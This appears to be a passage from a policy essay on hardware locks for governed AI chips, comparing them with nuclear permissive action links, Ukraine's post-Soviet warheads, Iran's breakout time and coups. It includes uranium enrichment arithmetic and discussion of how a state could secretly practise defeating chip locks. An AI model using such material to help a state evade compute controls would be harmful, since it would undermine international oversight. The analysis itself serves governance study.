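An AI chip could have a lock that works like a late PAL, and flexHEG's secure enclosure is one design for it. But false alarms would be a bigger problem for chips than for nuclear weapons. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons for Europe and could spare one, and a weapon spends nearly all its life in storage, where almost any disturbance is suspicious. A large data centre costs billions of dollars, people use it every day, and technicians are always opening racks and replacing parts. If the chips destroyed themselves whenever something looked odd, the operator would lose many of them to clumsy repairs.

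Disabling the chips would leave the site's buildings, power supply and cooling intact, so a government could install other chips there if it had them. A disabled bomb can't be restored this way, because whoever captures it can't buy a new core for it.

In another respect, chips are easier to protect, because a chip lock can fail quite often and still be useful, whereas a PAL has to be close to perfect. If a state seized 50 bombs and had an independent 5% chance of getting past each lock, it would have a 92% chance of ending up with at least one working bomb, which would be a disaster. With the same odds and 100,000 chips, it would end up with about 5,000 working chips, far too few to replace the data centre it had seized. In practice, though, the attempts would not really be independent, because engineers who learned a reliable method on the first few hundred chips could use it on all the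 rest, and the chips they ruined while learning would hardly matter.

A thief needs a bomb to work only once, so the lock has to hold until the owner gets the bomb back. AI compute is useful only while it keeps running, so keyholders can refuse each time its licence comes up for renewal. But a seized data centre will probably be running already, whereas a bomb in storage is normally locked. The closest nuclear comparison is a B-1 bomber on alert, which would take off with the PALs on its bombs already unlocked. The air force added a separate coded switch that kept the crew from releasing the bombs without further authorisation. Governed compute might need something similar, such as a second permission, beyond the ordinary licence, for the largest training runs.

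The biggest difference is that the United States holds the PAL codes and also owns the weapons. Camm did not remember the allies minding, since they already needed American permission to use the bombs. In 1971 the United States offered PAL technology to the Soviet Union to help it control its own weapons. The Soviets declined and, according to Bellovin, preferred to have people watch other people.

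A PAL therefore protects a government from everyone below it and from its allies, but it doesn't restrain the government itself. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* quotes Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, who thought that no safeguards could reliably prevent "misbehavior at the very apex of government". Giving the keys to several states is an attempt to prevent such misbehavior, but it makes locks that can destroy the hardware much harder to agree on. Kennedy could order locks that would ruin American bombs because nobody else owned them. To put the same kind of lock on a data centre in Virginia, an American president would have to accept that a quarrel with foreign keyholders, or a mistake by one of them, might permanently destroy some of the country's most valuable machines. It would be much easier for a president to agree to a lock that only delays the use of the chips.

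## Ukraine and the Soviet nuclear weapons, 1991 to 1996

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left thousands of nuclear weapons in Ukraine, but the launch codes for the long-range ones stayed in Moscow. For the next four and a half years, Ukraine had weapons on its soil that only another state could use. This is the closest case in nuclear history to a country hosting AI chips for which foreigners hold the keys.

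The long-range, or strategic, weapons were 130 SS-19 missiles with six warheads each, 46 SS-24 missiles with ten each, and the bombs and cruise missiles for 44 bombers. The missiles carried 1,240 warheads. Totals for strategic warheads range from 1,568 to about 1,900 because sources count the bombers' weapons differently. *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* (De Andreis and Calogero, 1995) explains that the lowest figure follows a treaty rule that counts fewer weapons on bombers than they carry. A middle figure of about 1,700 is reasonable. Ukraine also had nearly 2,900 short-range, or tactical, weapons. Even without the tactical weapons, it had more warheads on its territory than Britain, France and China combined.

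### Custody, payroll and launch codes

Yuriy Kostenko, the minister who led the Ukrainian parliament's working group on the weapons, told the Los Angeles Times (1993), "No one fully controls the weapons in Ukraine today." Russia could launch the missiles, but it could not take them away without force.

Ukraine had physical custody of the weapons, and in April 1992 President Leonid Kravchuk claimed administrative control as well. His government paid and housed the missile troops, decided their promotions and asked them to swear loyalty to Ukraine. The Los Angeles Times reported a year later that all the soldiers had sworn but some officers had not. De Andreis and Calogero say only about two-thirds of the personnel swore. The commander of the missile army in Ukraine did not swear until January 1994.

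The dispute over loyalty had begun before Kravchuk's decree. In February 1992, six bombers left a Ukrainian airbase, supposedly for training in Belarus, but flew on to Russia and never returned. The same month, a regiment of tanker pilots at the Uzin nuclear bomber base refused an order to fly to Russia and declared their loyalty to Ukraine. Mary Mycio, one of the Western journalists who drove out to see the pilots, found a single young recruit guarding the gate.

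Moscow kept the power to launch the weapons. The former Soviet republics had agreed that Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, would need the consent of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan before using them, and a telephone line was to connect the four leaders. But according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Anxious to Take Over Nuclear Arsenal*, Yeltsin also drew up a secret protocol that allegedly let him skip the call in an emergency.

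Ukraine's veto was weak in practice too. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, called it "primitive" (Blair (1992), in *Break-Up of the U.S.S.R.*). Kravchuk could cut the communications at the missile army's headquarters in Vinnytsia, but Moscow could bypass that headquarters. He also arranged to exchange codes with the general in command there, but this arrangement would work only if the general chose to consult him. Ukraine wanted a "blocking button". *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017), a history based on archives and interviews, says that the head of a Ukrainian missile-guidance firm told Kravchuk's Defence Council in April 1992 that nobody could add one without Russia's agreement.

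### How long the locks would have held

Senior Russian officers told TIME that Ukraine was doing all it could to break the launch codes and would need six months to a year. The item is undated but probably comes from 1993, because it describes Ukraine as refusing to go along with START, the American-Soviet treaty that cut strategic weapons. TIME's *Arms Control*, also from 1993 judging by the events it mentions, estimated that Ukraine would succeed in 12 to 18 months. Sinovets and Budjeryn, citing specialist studies from that year, give a range of 6 to 18 months. Blair (1993), in *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash*, thought that Ukraine might get round the locks quickly and have a credible missile force aimed at Moscow within several months, if Russia let it work undisturbed.

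The Russian officers had a reason to exaggerate, since an alarmed Washington would put more pressure on Ukraine. The Russian military and the CIA reportedly noticed Ukrainian attempts to interfere with the control system in 1993, but Sinovets and Budjeryn find these reports hard to corroborate or to distinguish from deliberate Russian attempts to raise alarm. In 1991, when Moscow benefited from the impression that the weapons were under firm control, a Soviet researcher told the US Senate that no missile could fly without codes from an elaborate 12-digit system. Hands (1993), in *A Black Sea spat with doomsday in waiting*, called that account disinformation and thought Ukraine could have its SS-24s ready by the autumn. Hands was a novelist relying on anonymous officers, so his article is poor evidence of how soon the missiles could have been ready.

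Ukrainians who wanted a better deal for giving up the weapons also gained if foreigners thought Ukraine was close to controlling them. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) still cites the estimate of 12 to 18 months to support the view that Ukraine gave in to threats, not to technical obstacles. Blair had no government to defend, but he was promoting a plan to put the warheads in jointly monitored storage, and a short estimate made the plan look more urgent. His view deserves the most weight because he had studied the Soviet command system in detail. He later called the locks on the cruise missiles "just gimmicks designed to buy time".

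Breaking the codes would not have been enough to deter Russia. A Ukrainian factory had built the SS-24s and could maintain them, but they could not hit anything closer than about 2,000 kilometres (2,700 by another account), which ruled out Moscow. The SS-19s could reach Moscow, but they ran on toxic liquid fuel and their service life ended in 1998. The targeting and guidance data had already been removed from the cruise missiles. De Andreis and Calogero thought Ukraine probably could not retarget its long-range missiles at all without satellite data it did not have. Blair treated retargeting as the one major obstacle left after the locks, but expected it to take months.

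*Denuclearization Again?* (Budjeryn and Sinovets, 2018) reports a much longer estimate, from a feasibility study that Ukrainian scientists carried out in 1993. The study found that Ukraine could set up centrifuge production and uranium enrichment in five to seven years. This is consistent with the Russian officers' estimate, which was for breaking the codes and did not involve enrichment. Ukraine would have needed enrichment to replace the warheads, which its foreign ministry expected to expire within five to ten years. A former head of the Ukrainian space agency remembered a price of $3 billion for enrichment, a warhead factory and a new control system for the SS-24s.

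Ukraine could therefore probably have got past some of the locks in 6 to 18 months, but a lasting arsenal would have taken most of a decade. Both estimates hold only if nobody interfered. Russia still had loyal officers at the bases and supplied Ukraine with oil, gas and nuclear fuel. According to TIME, it had also hinted to Washington "at very high levels" that it might attack before Ukraine gained control. Even six months would have given Russia ample time to notice and respond.

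### From Lisbon to Budapest

Ukraine promised to give up nuclear weapons before it became independent. In July 1990 its parliament, the Rada, declared that the country would not receive, make or acquire them. One reason was the Chernobyl accident four years earlier. Another was the system for controlling the weapons. Volodymyr Vassylenko, the diplomat who wrote the clause, later explained that a nuclear force in Ukraine would always be tied to Russia's, so a nuclear Ukraine "could not have full independence".

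In December 1991, Ukraine agreed to send the tactical weapons to Russia by July 1992 and to get rid of the strategic ones by the end of 1994. Kravchuk halted the tactical transfers in February 1992, complaining that Ukraine could not verify that Russia was destroying the weapons. Strong American pressure and a deal on verification restarted the transfers in April, and the last tactical weapons left in early May.

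The strategic weapons took four more years to remove. On 23 May 1992, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed the Lisbon Protocol, which made them parties to START alongside the United States and Russia. The three promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which they would renounce nuclear weapons, "in the shortest possible time". The protocol gave Ukraine a way to delay START, which could not take effect until all five countries had ratified it. Russia's parliament also decided to hold the treaty back until the three had joined the NPT.

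Ukraine then began to claim the weapons as property. In December 1992, its foreign ministry asserted a right to own "all components of nuclear warheads". A Russian negotiator's account of the talks, published in *Russia in Global Affairs*, suggests that the ministry chose this phrase so that nobody could accuse it of claiming nuclear weapons.

Ukraine and Russia also disputed maintenance. Ukraine depended on Russia to service the warheads, but TIME reported that Ukraine no longer let Russian engineers do routine work on the missiles. In November 1993, Russia's foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, said that the warheads would be safe for only another 24 months and warned of a catastrophe "greater than Chernobyl" (Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine Warheads Risk Catastrophe, Russian Says*). Kozyrev was leaving for talks about getting the warheads back, and The Independent noted that Moscow had been producing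 such reports for months. Still, independent specialists agreed that Ukraine couldn't maintain the warheads properly. Ukraine had some leverage too, because its missile factory serviced SS-18s in Russia.

Yeltsin and Kravchuk nearly reached a deal in September 1993 at Massandra, in Crimea. Their officials agreed protocols on dismantling the weapons and on compensation, but the two sides could not agree on a final document and the summit failed. In November, the Rada ratified START with 13 conditions. It offered to give up only 36% of the delivery vehicles and 42% of the warheads, and refused to be bound by the promise to join the NPT.

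The United States then joined the negotiations as a mediator, and on 14 January 1994 the three presidents signed the Trilateral Statement. Ukraine would send all its warheads to Russia and receive compensation for the uranium in them, worth an estimated $1 billion, mostly as fuel for its nuclear power stations. Ukraine insisted that the fuel arrive at the same pace as the warheads left. It had to ship at least 200 warheads in the first ten months. By early October it had sent 360, and Russia had supplied 100 tonnes of fuel.

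In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine joined the NPT the same day. De Andreis and Calogero found no particular guarantee in the text beyond those Ukraine would have had under existing agreements. The last warhead left for Russia on 1 June 1996, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance*.

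### Why Ukraine gave them up

Ukraine had enough time to unlock the weapons but does not seem to have wanted operational control of them, which suggests that the locks did not decide the outcome. The last transfer came 53 months after the end of the Soviet Union, almost three times the longest estimate for breaking the codes. The chief of Ukraine's General Staff said that nobody had ever asked his staff to work out how to take operational control. Kravchuk and Kostenko, who disagreed about much else, both said that the government never seriously considered it.

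The tactical weapons are further evidence that locks were not all that stood between Ukraine and a nuclear force. Blair wrote in 1992 that most of these weapons lacked adequate locks of their own. If locks had been the only obstacle, Ukraine would have had the most reason to keep them, but it gave them up first. The comparison is imperfect, because tactical weapons were easier to move and special custodians under Moscow's Defence Ministry guarded them in storage.

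Money clearly mattered. Ukraine's economy was in a dire state, and the country would have struggled to find $3 billion for a weapons industry, while giving up the warheads brought in reactor fuel and aid. In March 1994, President Clinton doubled American assistance, to $350 million for disarmament and $350 million for economic reform. But the Rada had turned down a lot of money before 1994, so money alone doesn't explain the timing.

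Euromaidan Press favors pressure as the explanation for Ukraine's disarmament. It points to American threats of isolation, Russian threats to cut off oil and gas, and a 1993 poll in which 45% of Ukrainians wanted nuclear status and 35% wanted disarmament. Kravchuk reportedly called pressure from Washington his "biggest headache" (RFE/RL's *Inside The Program To Dismantle Ukraine's Nuclear Weapons*). But pressure alone worked badly. In the summer of 1993, Blair observed that more of it seemed only to strengthen support for keeping the weapons. According to De Andreis and Calogero, American officials reached a similar conclusion later that year and let aid begin before Ukraine had ratified anything; the breakthrough came within months.

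Sinovets and Budjeryn argue that Ukraine's leaders were never very interested in nuclear deterrence. When Kravchuk talked about the weapons' military use, he imagined having to fire them and was horrified. A foreign ministry memo of February 1993 listed the benefits of keeping them and put deterrence last, after prestige and a stronger negotiating position. The one prominent advocate of a deterrent, General Volodymyr Tolubko, wanted to run it jointly with Russia, the country most of his colleagues feared.

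This explanation is persuasive about Kravchuk and the diplomats, but less so about parliament. When the American scholar John Mearsheimer published an article urging Ukraine to keep a deterrent, an NGO gave the Rada a translation and a rebuttal. Members asked for 70 more copies of the article and none of the rebuttal. Many records are still secret, and the leaders who say they never considered taking control were speaking more than twenty years later. In a later article, Budjeryn (2022) gives a broader explanation based on ideas about national security, domestic politics, American leadership and the international rules against proliferation.

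The locks probably mattered most at the beginning. Without them, Ukraine would have been a working nuclear power on its first day, even though no one had decided that it should be. To get working weapons despite the locks, it would have had to start a conspicuous project that would anger Moscow and Washington before it produced anything. The locks made keeping the weapons a hard choice and left time for threats, money and second thoughts to have an effect, but they didn't make Ukraine disarm.

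Ukraine also used the time to bargain. It had promised early on to disarm for nothing, and it could not fire the missiles, but everyone else wanted them gone, so it was able to get fuel, aid and international recognition in return. The National Security Archive's *The Budapest Memorandum 1994 After 30 Years* (2024) lists forgiveness of oil and gas debts as part of the trade and describes the warheads as deteriorating. An adviser to Ukraine's parliament told visiting American scientists that Ukrainians expected the United States to intervene if Russia invaded while the weapons were still there.

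### Hosting chips that others can lock

A country hosting compute that needs foreign keys to run would be in much the same position as Ukraine. Suppose the Netherlands had a data centre whose operating licences needed signatures from several other governments. The Dutch government would control the police outside and the electricity supply, and could probably win over the staff, as Kyiv did with many of the missile troops. It might be unable to run the chips without the foreign signatures, but it could refuse to let anyone remove them and ask for something in return for giving them up.

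A country holding AI chips would have to bargain much faster than Ukraine did. Ukraine's warheads had years of life left, and their uranium would be valuable even afterwards. AI chips age much faster and would be obsolete by the end of a negotiation as long as Ukraine's. Their owners would also lose money every day the chips sat idle, whereas Russia and the United States were happy for the missiles never to be used.

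A firm in Kharkiv had made the devices that blocked unauthorised access to Soviet missiles, which is partly why specialists thought Ukraine might get past the codes within months. The chipmaking countries in MacAskill's proposed project might likewise be better than most at getting past a chip lock, which is a reason for caution in choosing where to put governed chips.

Before the chips arrive, a host would also be wise to get its own way to stop them. Ukraine asked for its blocking button after the system was in place, when Russia could refuse.

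Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, breaking the promises it made at Budapest. By late 2014, 49% of Ukrainians wanted nuclear weapons again. Kimball, of the Arms Control Association, warned in March 2014 that other states without nuclear weapons would find security assurances harder to trust. Budjeryn and Sinovets expect future disarmament deals to cost more and to need firmer commitments.

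Ukraine gave up something closer to a chance to build a deterrent than a working deterrent, though many people now conclude that its weapons would have kept Russia out. By 2014 the inherited warheads would have been long past their service life, and Ukraine would have had working replacements only if it had paid for the enrichment plant and the warhead factory and survived Russia's reaction to them. Even Kostenko, who fought to delay disarmament, says the mistake was to accept too little money and too weak a security commitment.

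Governments that host other people's chips will probably remember Russia's invasions of Ukraine more than the weapons' service lives. They may demand payment in installments while they still hold the chips, as Ukraine received reactor fuel in shipments while it still had weapons to withhold. They may also put little value on promises due after the chips are gone.

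## Iran's breakout time, 2013 to 2026

In the talks over Iran's nuclear programme, American officials chose the delay they wanted and then negotiated limits that would produce it, whereas nobody chose how long the locks on Ukraine's missiles would hold. *Breakout time* is the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one nuclear weapon once it decided to. Iran's was a matter of weeks when the talks began, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). American negotiators had instructions to raise it to a year and keep it there for at least a decade.

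The talks produced an interim agreement in November 2013 and a full one, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015. The United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China offered relief from sanctions, while Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium and closer inspection by the IAEA.

### Where the year came from

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Fuel for power reactors typically has less than 5%, and weapons use about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed, and engineers measure the effort in *separative work units* (SWU). Turning F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste takes

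SWU = P·V(x<sub>P</sub>) + W·V(x<sub>W</sub>) − F·V(x<sub>F</sub>), with V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

where x is the share of uranium-235 in each.

The usual benchmark for one weapon is 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, and keep 300 kg of gas enriched to 3.67%. Based on production records, each IR-1 averaged 0.79 SWU a year, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*. The waste is typically 0.3 to 0.4% uranium-235, according to the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*. The calculation below uses 0.3%.

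| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Work needed to make 25 kg at 90% from natural uranium | 4,820 SWU |
| Work already done on the 300 kg of gas, which contains 203 kg of uranium | 940 SWU |
| Work left to do | 3,880 SWU |
| Yearly output of 5,060 centrifuges at 0.79 SWU each | 4,000 SWU |
| Time needed | 0.97 years, or 11.6 months |

This is close to the official twelve months, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. At 1 SWU per centrifuge per year, it would fall to just over nine months. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, by an official who had helped write the American factsheet on the 2013 agreement, uses 1 SWU and still defends the full year. That estimate holds only if Iran would have lost nearly three months rearranging its equipment. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, also got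 shorter times than the US government and wanted to know what it had assumed.

Before the deal, the official estimate of Iran's breakout time was two to three months. Iran was running about 9,000 IR-1 centrifuges and had several tonnes of low-enriched uranium gas to feed them. The Wisconsin Project, which assumes a slightly smaller bomb, calculates that 9,000 machines would need 1.6 months with that gas and 6.8 months with natural uranium, while 5,060 machines would need 2.9 and 12 months. Removing the gas therefore lengthened the delay much more than removing machines did, because low-enriched uranium is what the physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser call "stored enrichment work".

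### Kuperman's three months

In June 2015, Alan Kuperman, a political scientist at the University of Texas, argued in the *New York Times* that the real breakout time under the deal would be about three months. He called Obama's main argument for the deal, that it would extend breakout time, "effectively worthless". Graham Allison and Gary Samore, who had been Obama's White House coordinator for arms control, replied a week later in the Belfer Center's *The Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*.

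Kuperman first objected that Iran would not limit itself to 5,060 centrifuges if it raced for a bomb, because the deal let it keep about 14,000 more in storage. Allison and Samore answered that Iran would need weeks or months to reassemble them, and that inspectors would notice at once. Brookings adds that Iran had never installed more than about 6,000 in a year, and that badly balanced centrifuges tend to break. But the head of Iran's nuclear agency had warned that it could restore them all within 45 days, which a later Belfer Center brief calls plausible. Based on the figures in the table, adding 500 centrifuges a month would cut the breakout time from a year to about eight months, and having all 14,000 back after 45 days would cut it to just over four.

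Kuperman's second objection was that Iran could keep large amounts of enriched uranium in solid form and turn it back into gas within weeks. He was wrong, because the final text counts uranium in other chemical forms towards the 300 kg limit.

Kuperman also thought that Iran could build a bomb with 13 kg of weapons-grade uranium instead of the 27 kg that he said Obama's estimate assumed. Allison and Samore replied that a country building its first bomb would want more material. This is reasonable, but the amount affects breakout time more than they implied. By the same calculation, a 13 kg bomb would take less than five months, because the permitted stockpile already covers a much larger share of the enrichment work. The Wisconsin Project assumes 16 kg in the finished core, as in an Iraqi design that had circulated on the black market. With its allowance for processing losses, that gives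 about nine months.

Kuperman's estimate of three months is therefore possible if Iran could have put every stored centrifuge back into service in 45 days and was willing to rely on a small bomb. Even so, the extension may have been useful. To move that fast, Iran would have had to remove thousands of centrifuges from a warehouse that the IAEA monitored day and night, which would have alerted inspectors at the start.

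### Material, weapons and secret plants

After enriching enough uranium gas for a bomb, Iran would still have had to turn the gas into metal, shape the core, build the explosives around it and fit the result to a missile. American intelligence thought in 2015 that these steps would take about a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Iran could have done much of this work while the centrifuges were running, so the total time to a weapon was also about a year. Other estimates were longer. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) cites a leaked Israeli assessment of six months for the material and two years for the weapon.

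One bomb would also have been hardly worth the risk. The American think tank FPRI pointed out in early 2015 that Iran would have to test its first device to convince others it had a bomb, and would then have nothing left to deter an attack. Even material for three bombs might not be enough if a test failed. A sensible breakout would therefore take longer than the official figure, giving others more time to notice.

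Secret plants were a more serious problem. The official one-year estimate assumed that Iran would use sites inspectors already knew about, but American intelligence thought Iran was more likely to use hidden ones. This was plausible, since Iran had built both of its main enrichment plants in secret. A twelve-month breakout time at the declared plants would mean little if Iran could enrich uranium somewhere else. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* answers that the deal also strengthened inspections, and that its realistic aim was to make breakout difficult and unattractive rather than impossible.

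FPRI doubted that a longer delay was desirable. It argued that the United States or Israel needed only a few weeks to bomb the plants, and that a government already racing to build a bomb was unlikely to be talked out of it. Iran might be more afraid to start if it expected to be bombed at once than if it expected a year of talks. FPRI also quoted Samore as saying that the administration needed a one-year figure "to sell the deal to Congress and U.S. allies".

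### What a year was supposed to allow

Heinonen gives the best defence of a long breakout time, which he divides into time to detect a violation and time to act on it. If Iran broke the rules openly, inspectors would know within about two weeks, and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to respond formally. If Iran tried to hide the work, laboratory results from environmental samples would take at least two months, and a second round of samples and explanations would take at least another month.

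If Iran secretly began a breakout at a declared plant, a one-year breakout time would leave governments about nine months to negotiate, restore sanctions, or prepare an attack. Under the old two-to-three-month estimate, Iran might have finished before the laboratory confirmed anything. JINSA (2022), a pro-Israel research group that criticised the deal, similarly warned that a breakout time under two months could be too short to detect and stop a dash for the bomb.

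This seems a good reason to prefer twelve months to three, but it doesn't show that governments would have used the extra nine months well. Heinonen expected Iran to drag out disputes over what counted as a violation. FPRI worried that Iran could let its stockpile grow past the limit by faking a breakdown or a shipping delay, because nobody would start a war over a failure to act.

### From a year to a week

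President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, and in January 2019 American intelligence still estimated its breakout time at about twelve months. Iran then began to exceed the limits one at a time, telling the IAEA in advance. The Arms Control Association thought Iran was pressing for sanctions relief rather than rushing to build a bomb.

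*Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (Albright and Burkhard, 2020) estimated that Iran's breakout time had fallen to 3.8 months by late February 2020. Official estimates later fell much further.

| Date | Estimated breakout time | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2013 agreement | 2 to 3 months | US government |
| January 2019 | About 12 months | US intelligence |
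| February 2020 | 3.1 to 4.6 months | Albright and Burkhard |
| June 2020 | 3 to 6 months | Arms Control Association |
| March 2022 | As little as one week | US State Department |
| May 2025 | Probably less than one week | US Defense Intelligence Agency |

Breakout time fell mostly because of Iran's stockpile. Enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and Iran went on to 60%. Making 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium from 60% material takes only about 60 separative work units if the operators leave a fair amount of uranium-235 in the waste. In theory, the 5,060 old centrifuges that the deal allowed could do that in less than a week.

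Iran had also learned to run better centrifuges. State Department officials thought that breakout time would stay under a year even if Iran shipped its uranium abroad and returned fully to the deal's limits, because its engineers would keep this knowledge and could use it in a breakout.

With a breakout time of one week, Heinonen's calculation no longer works, because inspectors might need two weeks to notice even an open violation. Iran had also ended the extra monitoring under the deal in February 2021, so governments had to rely on their intelligence agencies to detect a breakout attempt before it began. In August 2024, a US intelligence spokesperson said the agencies could detect an Iranian effort to build a weapon.

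### The strikes of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. The United States joined in and struck the underground enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the tunnels at Isfahan. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. It did not destroy the uranium Iran had enriched to 60%, which was in tunnels too deep for American bombs.

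When Israel attacked in 2025, Iran's breakout time had been about a week for three years, so breakout time alone doesn't explain why Israel attacked then. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence official, gives a more convincing explanation in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026). In 2024, American and Israeli intelligence detected Iranian research that would help turn nuclear material into a weapon, and Iran reportedly began looking at a crude device late that year or early in 2025. Meanwhile, Israel had crippled Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and destroyed Iran's best air defences. The Biden administration had urged Israel not to hit the nuclear sites, but Trump was willing to let Israel hit them.

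Prime Minister Netanyahu said of the time Iran needed to finish a weapon, "It could be a year. It could be within a few months." He did not claim that it was a week, which suggests that Israel was not reacting to an Iranian dash for a bomb already under way.

Still, the short breakout time contributed to Israel's decision to strike. In 2020 the Arms Control Association had warned that governments might justify a strike by citing only the time Iran needed to make enough nuclear material for a bomb, because that estimate implied they had to stop Iran before it had enough. Israel could have waited for clearer evidence that Iran had decided to build a weapon if it had a year's warning, but with only a week's it had to trust its spies to detect such a decision almost immediately. Brewer thinks Israel did trust them, which makes the weapons research and the chance to strike a weakened enemy look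 more important than the short breakout time. It isn't clear from the evidence how much each factor contributed.

Iran had hoped that being close to a bomb would protect it. In 2024 its officials threatened to build one if Israel attacked its nuclear sites, but they made such threats less often as the danger grew. Brewer concludes that being so close helped bring on the attack it was meant to deter.

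### A year again, without inspectors

According to Middle East Eye's *US intel says war on Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear programme* (2026), American intelligence estimated before the strikes that Iran could produce the material and build a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards raised the estimate to between nine months and a year. That is close to the one-year figure from the 2015 deal, but the earlier figure covered only the time to produce the material. The deal also provided inspectors who could report a breakout on its first day, whereas the IAEA has had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025.

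The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Trump's stated aims included keeping Iran from a nuclear weapon and destroying its missile industry, and Brewer describes an attempt to topple the government. Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters in May that two months of war had not changed the American estimate of Iran's nuclear timeline. A ceasefire began in April, and Iran reaffirmed in a June memorandum with Washington that it would not develop nuclear weapons. The two countries were still fighting by October, though less than before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026).

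The IAEA estimates that Iran has 440.9 kg of uranium gas enriched to up to 60%. Iran Watch calculated that a slightly smaller stock, 408.6 kg, could supply 12 weapons after further enrichment. Iran's foreign minister said in March that the enriched uranium was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it, but nobody outside Iran can check this. Four Western governments complained in November that the IAEA had lost track of the stock for a year and a half (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

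Iran also has an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing started. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. China and Russia can veto any sanctions there, so Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the step as largely symbolic.

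A published breakout time for Iran would now be close to guesswork, because the amount of usable uranium and the number of working centrifuges are unknown. American and Iranian officials have said that enrichment has not resumed, which is somewhat reassuring.

### Who used the time

The deal's year of warning was in place from January 2016, when the deal took effect, until the middle of 2019. Iran did not try to break out during that time, so nobody used the warning for its stated purpose. The year may have helped to discourage an attempt. But the length of the delay can't explain much of Iran's restraint, because Iran did not try to break out when its breakout time was a week either. Brewer gives more credit to Iran's fear that Israel or the United States would detect an attempt and stop it.

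The deal was also meant to give the parties a decade or more to improve relations or negotiate a longer agreement. The United States gave up most of that time by leaving in the third year. Iran then used the shrinking breakout time as leverage, with some success. In November 2023 and March 2024, the United States refrained from censuring Iran at the IAEA, partly for fear that Iran would expand its programme. Israel used the later years most effectively, though for war. It spent much of 2024 destroying the forces that Iran would have used to retaliate.

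The deal was still valuable because it kept Iran's low-enriched uranium below one bomb's worth for more than three years, and inspectors knew where it was. Bombing has since damaged far more equipment than the deal removed, but it left a larger and more dangerous stockpile that nobody can account for.

### One number for a compute lock

Keyholders of AI compute will probably want a figure like Iran's one-year breakout time, because politicians can understand it and negotiators can bargain over it. Suppose they announce that a government would need 180 days to get past the lock on a data centre. To be accurate, they would have to say that engineers expect a state with a given budget to need 180 days to free, say, half of the 100,000 chips there, without having studied the chips before or getting help from a keyholder. Changing any of those conditions could change the estimate as much as the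 size of the bomb or the speed of the centrifuges changed Iran's.

Anyone giving the figure would also have to specify what the chips can do at the end of the delay. Iran's material still needed months of work before it became a weapon, and a government without a finished model would still have to train one after day 180. The weights of a finished model would be like Iran's 60% uranium, with most of the work already done. The delay that matters could then shrink to the time needed to unlock enough chips to run the model, even if the lock were as strong as ever. A stockpile of unused operating licences could also shorten the delay.

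A delay figure for one data centre would leave out chips the government owns elsewhere, just as the official one-year estimate for Iran left out secret plants. It would also leave out how long foreign keyholders would take to notice and act. If they needed 150 of the 180 days, publishing the remaining 30 would be more useful, along with a range and the assumptions used.

The estimated delay would also need regular revision. Iran's breakout time fell from a year to a week in about three years, mostly through activity that inspectors could see and count. But a government could secretly practise bypassing the controls on a few governed chips in a laboratory, and the keyholders might still be quoting 180 days long after its engineers could do it in 20.

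## Coups and self-coups: Moscow 1991, Lima 1992, Seoul 2024

Iran's breakout time gave foreign governments a chance to act. When a government seizes power in its own country, its soldiers, police and officials are usually better placed than foreign governments to stop it, and they may have only hours to decide. In a *coup*, people inside the state overthrow its leader by force or the threat of force. In a *self-coup*, a leader already in office seizes unlawful power, often by shutting down parliament or the courts. A president who sent troops to take over a data centre from its other keyholders would probably be attempting a self-coup.

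### Why officers back the likely winner

The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power*, treats a coup as a *coordination game*, in which each person's best choice depends on what everyone else chooses. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, officers on the ground can rarely tell whether a coup will work, and choosing the wrong side is very dangerous. They therefore look for signs of what other officers will do. Successful plotters bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them, according to a review in Australian Outlook, a tactic Singh calls "making a fact".

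A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Let p be the chance that the coup succeeds, c the cost to an officer of ending up on the losing side, and v the cost of acting against the officer's own convictions by joining. Joining then has an expected cost of (1 − p)c + v, and opposing the coup costs pc. Joining is cheaper when

p > 1/2 + v/(2c)

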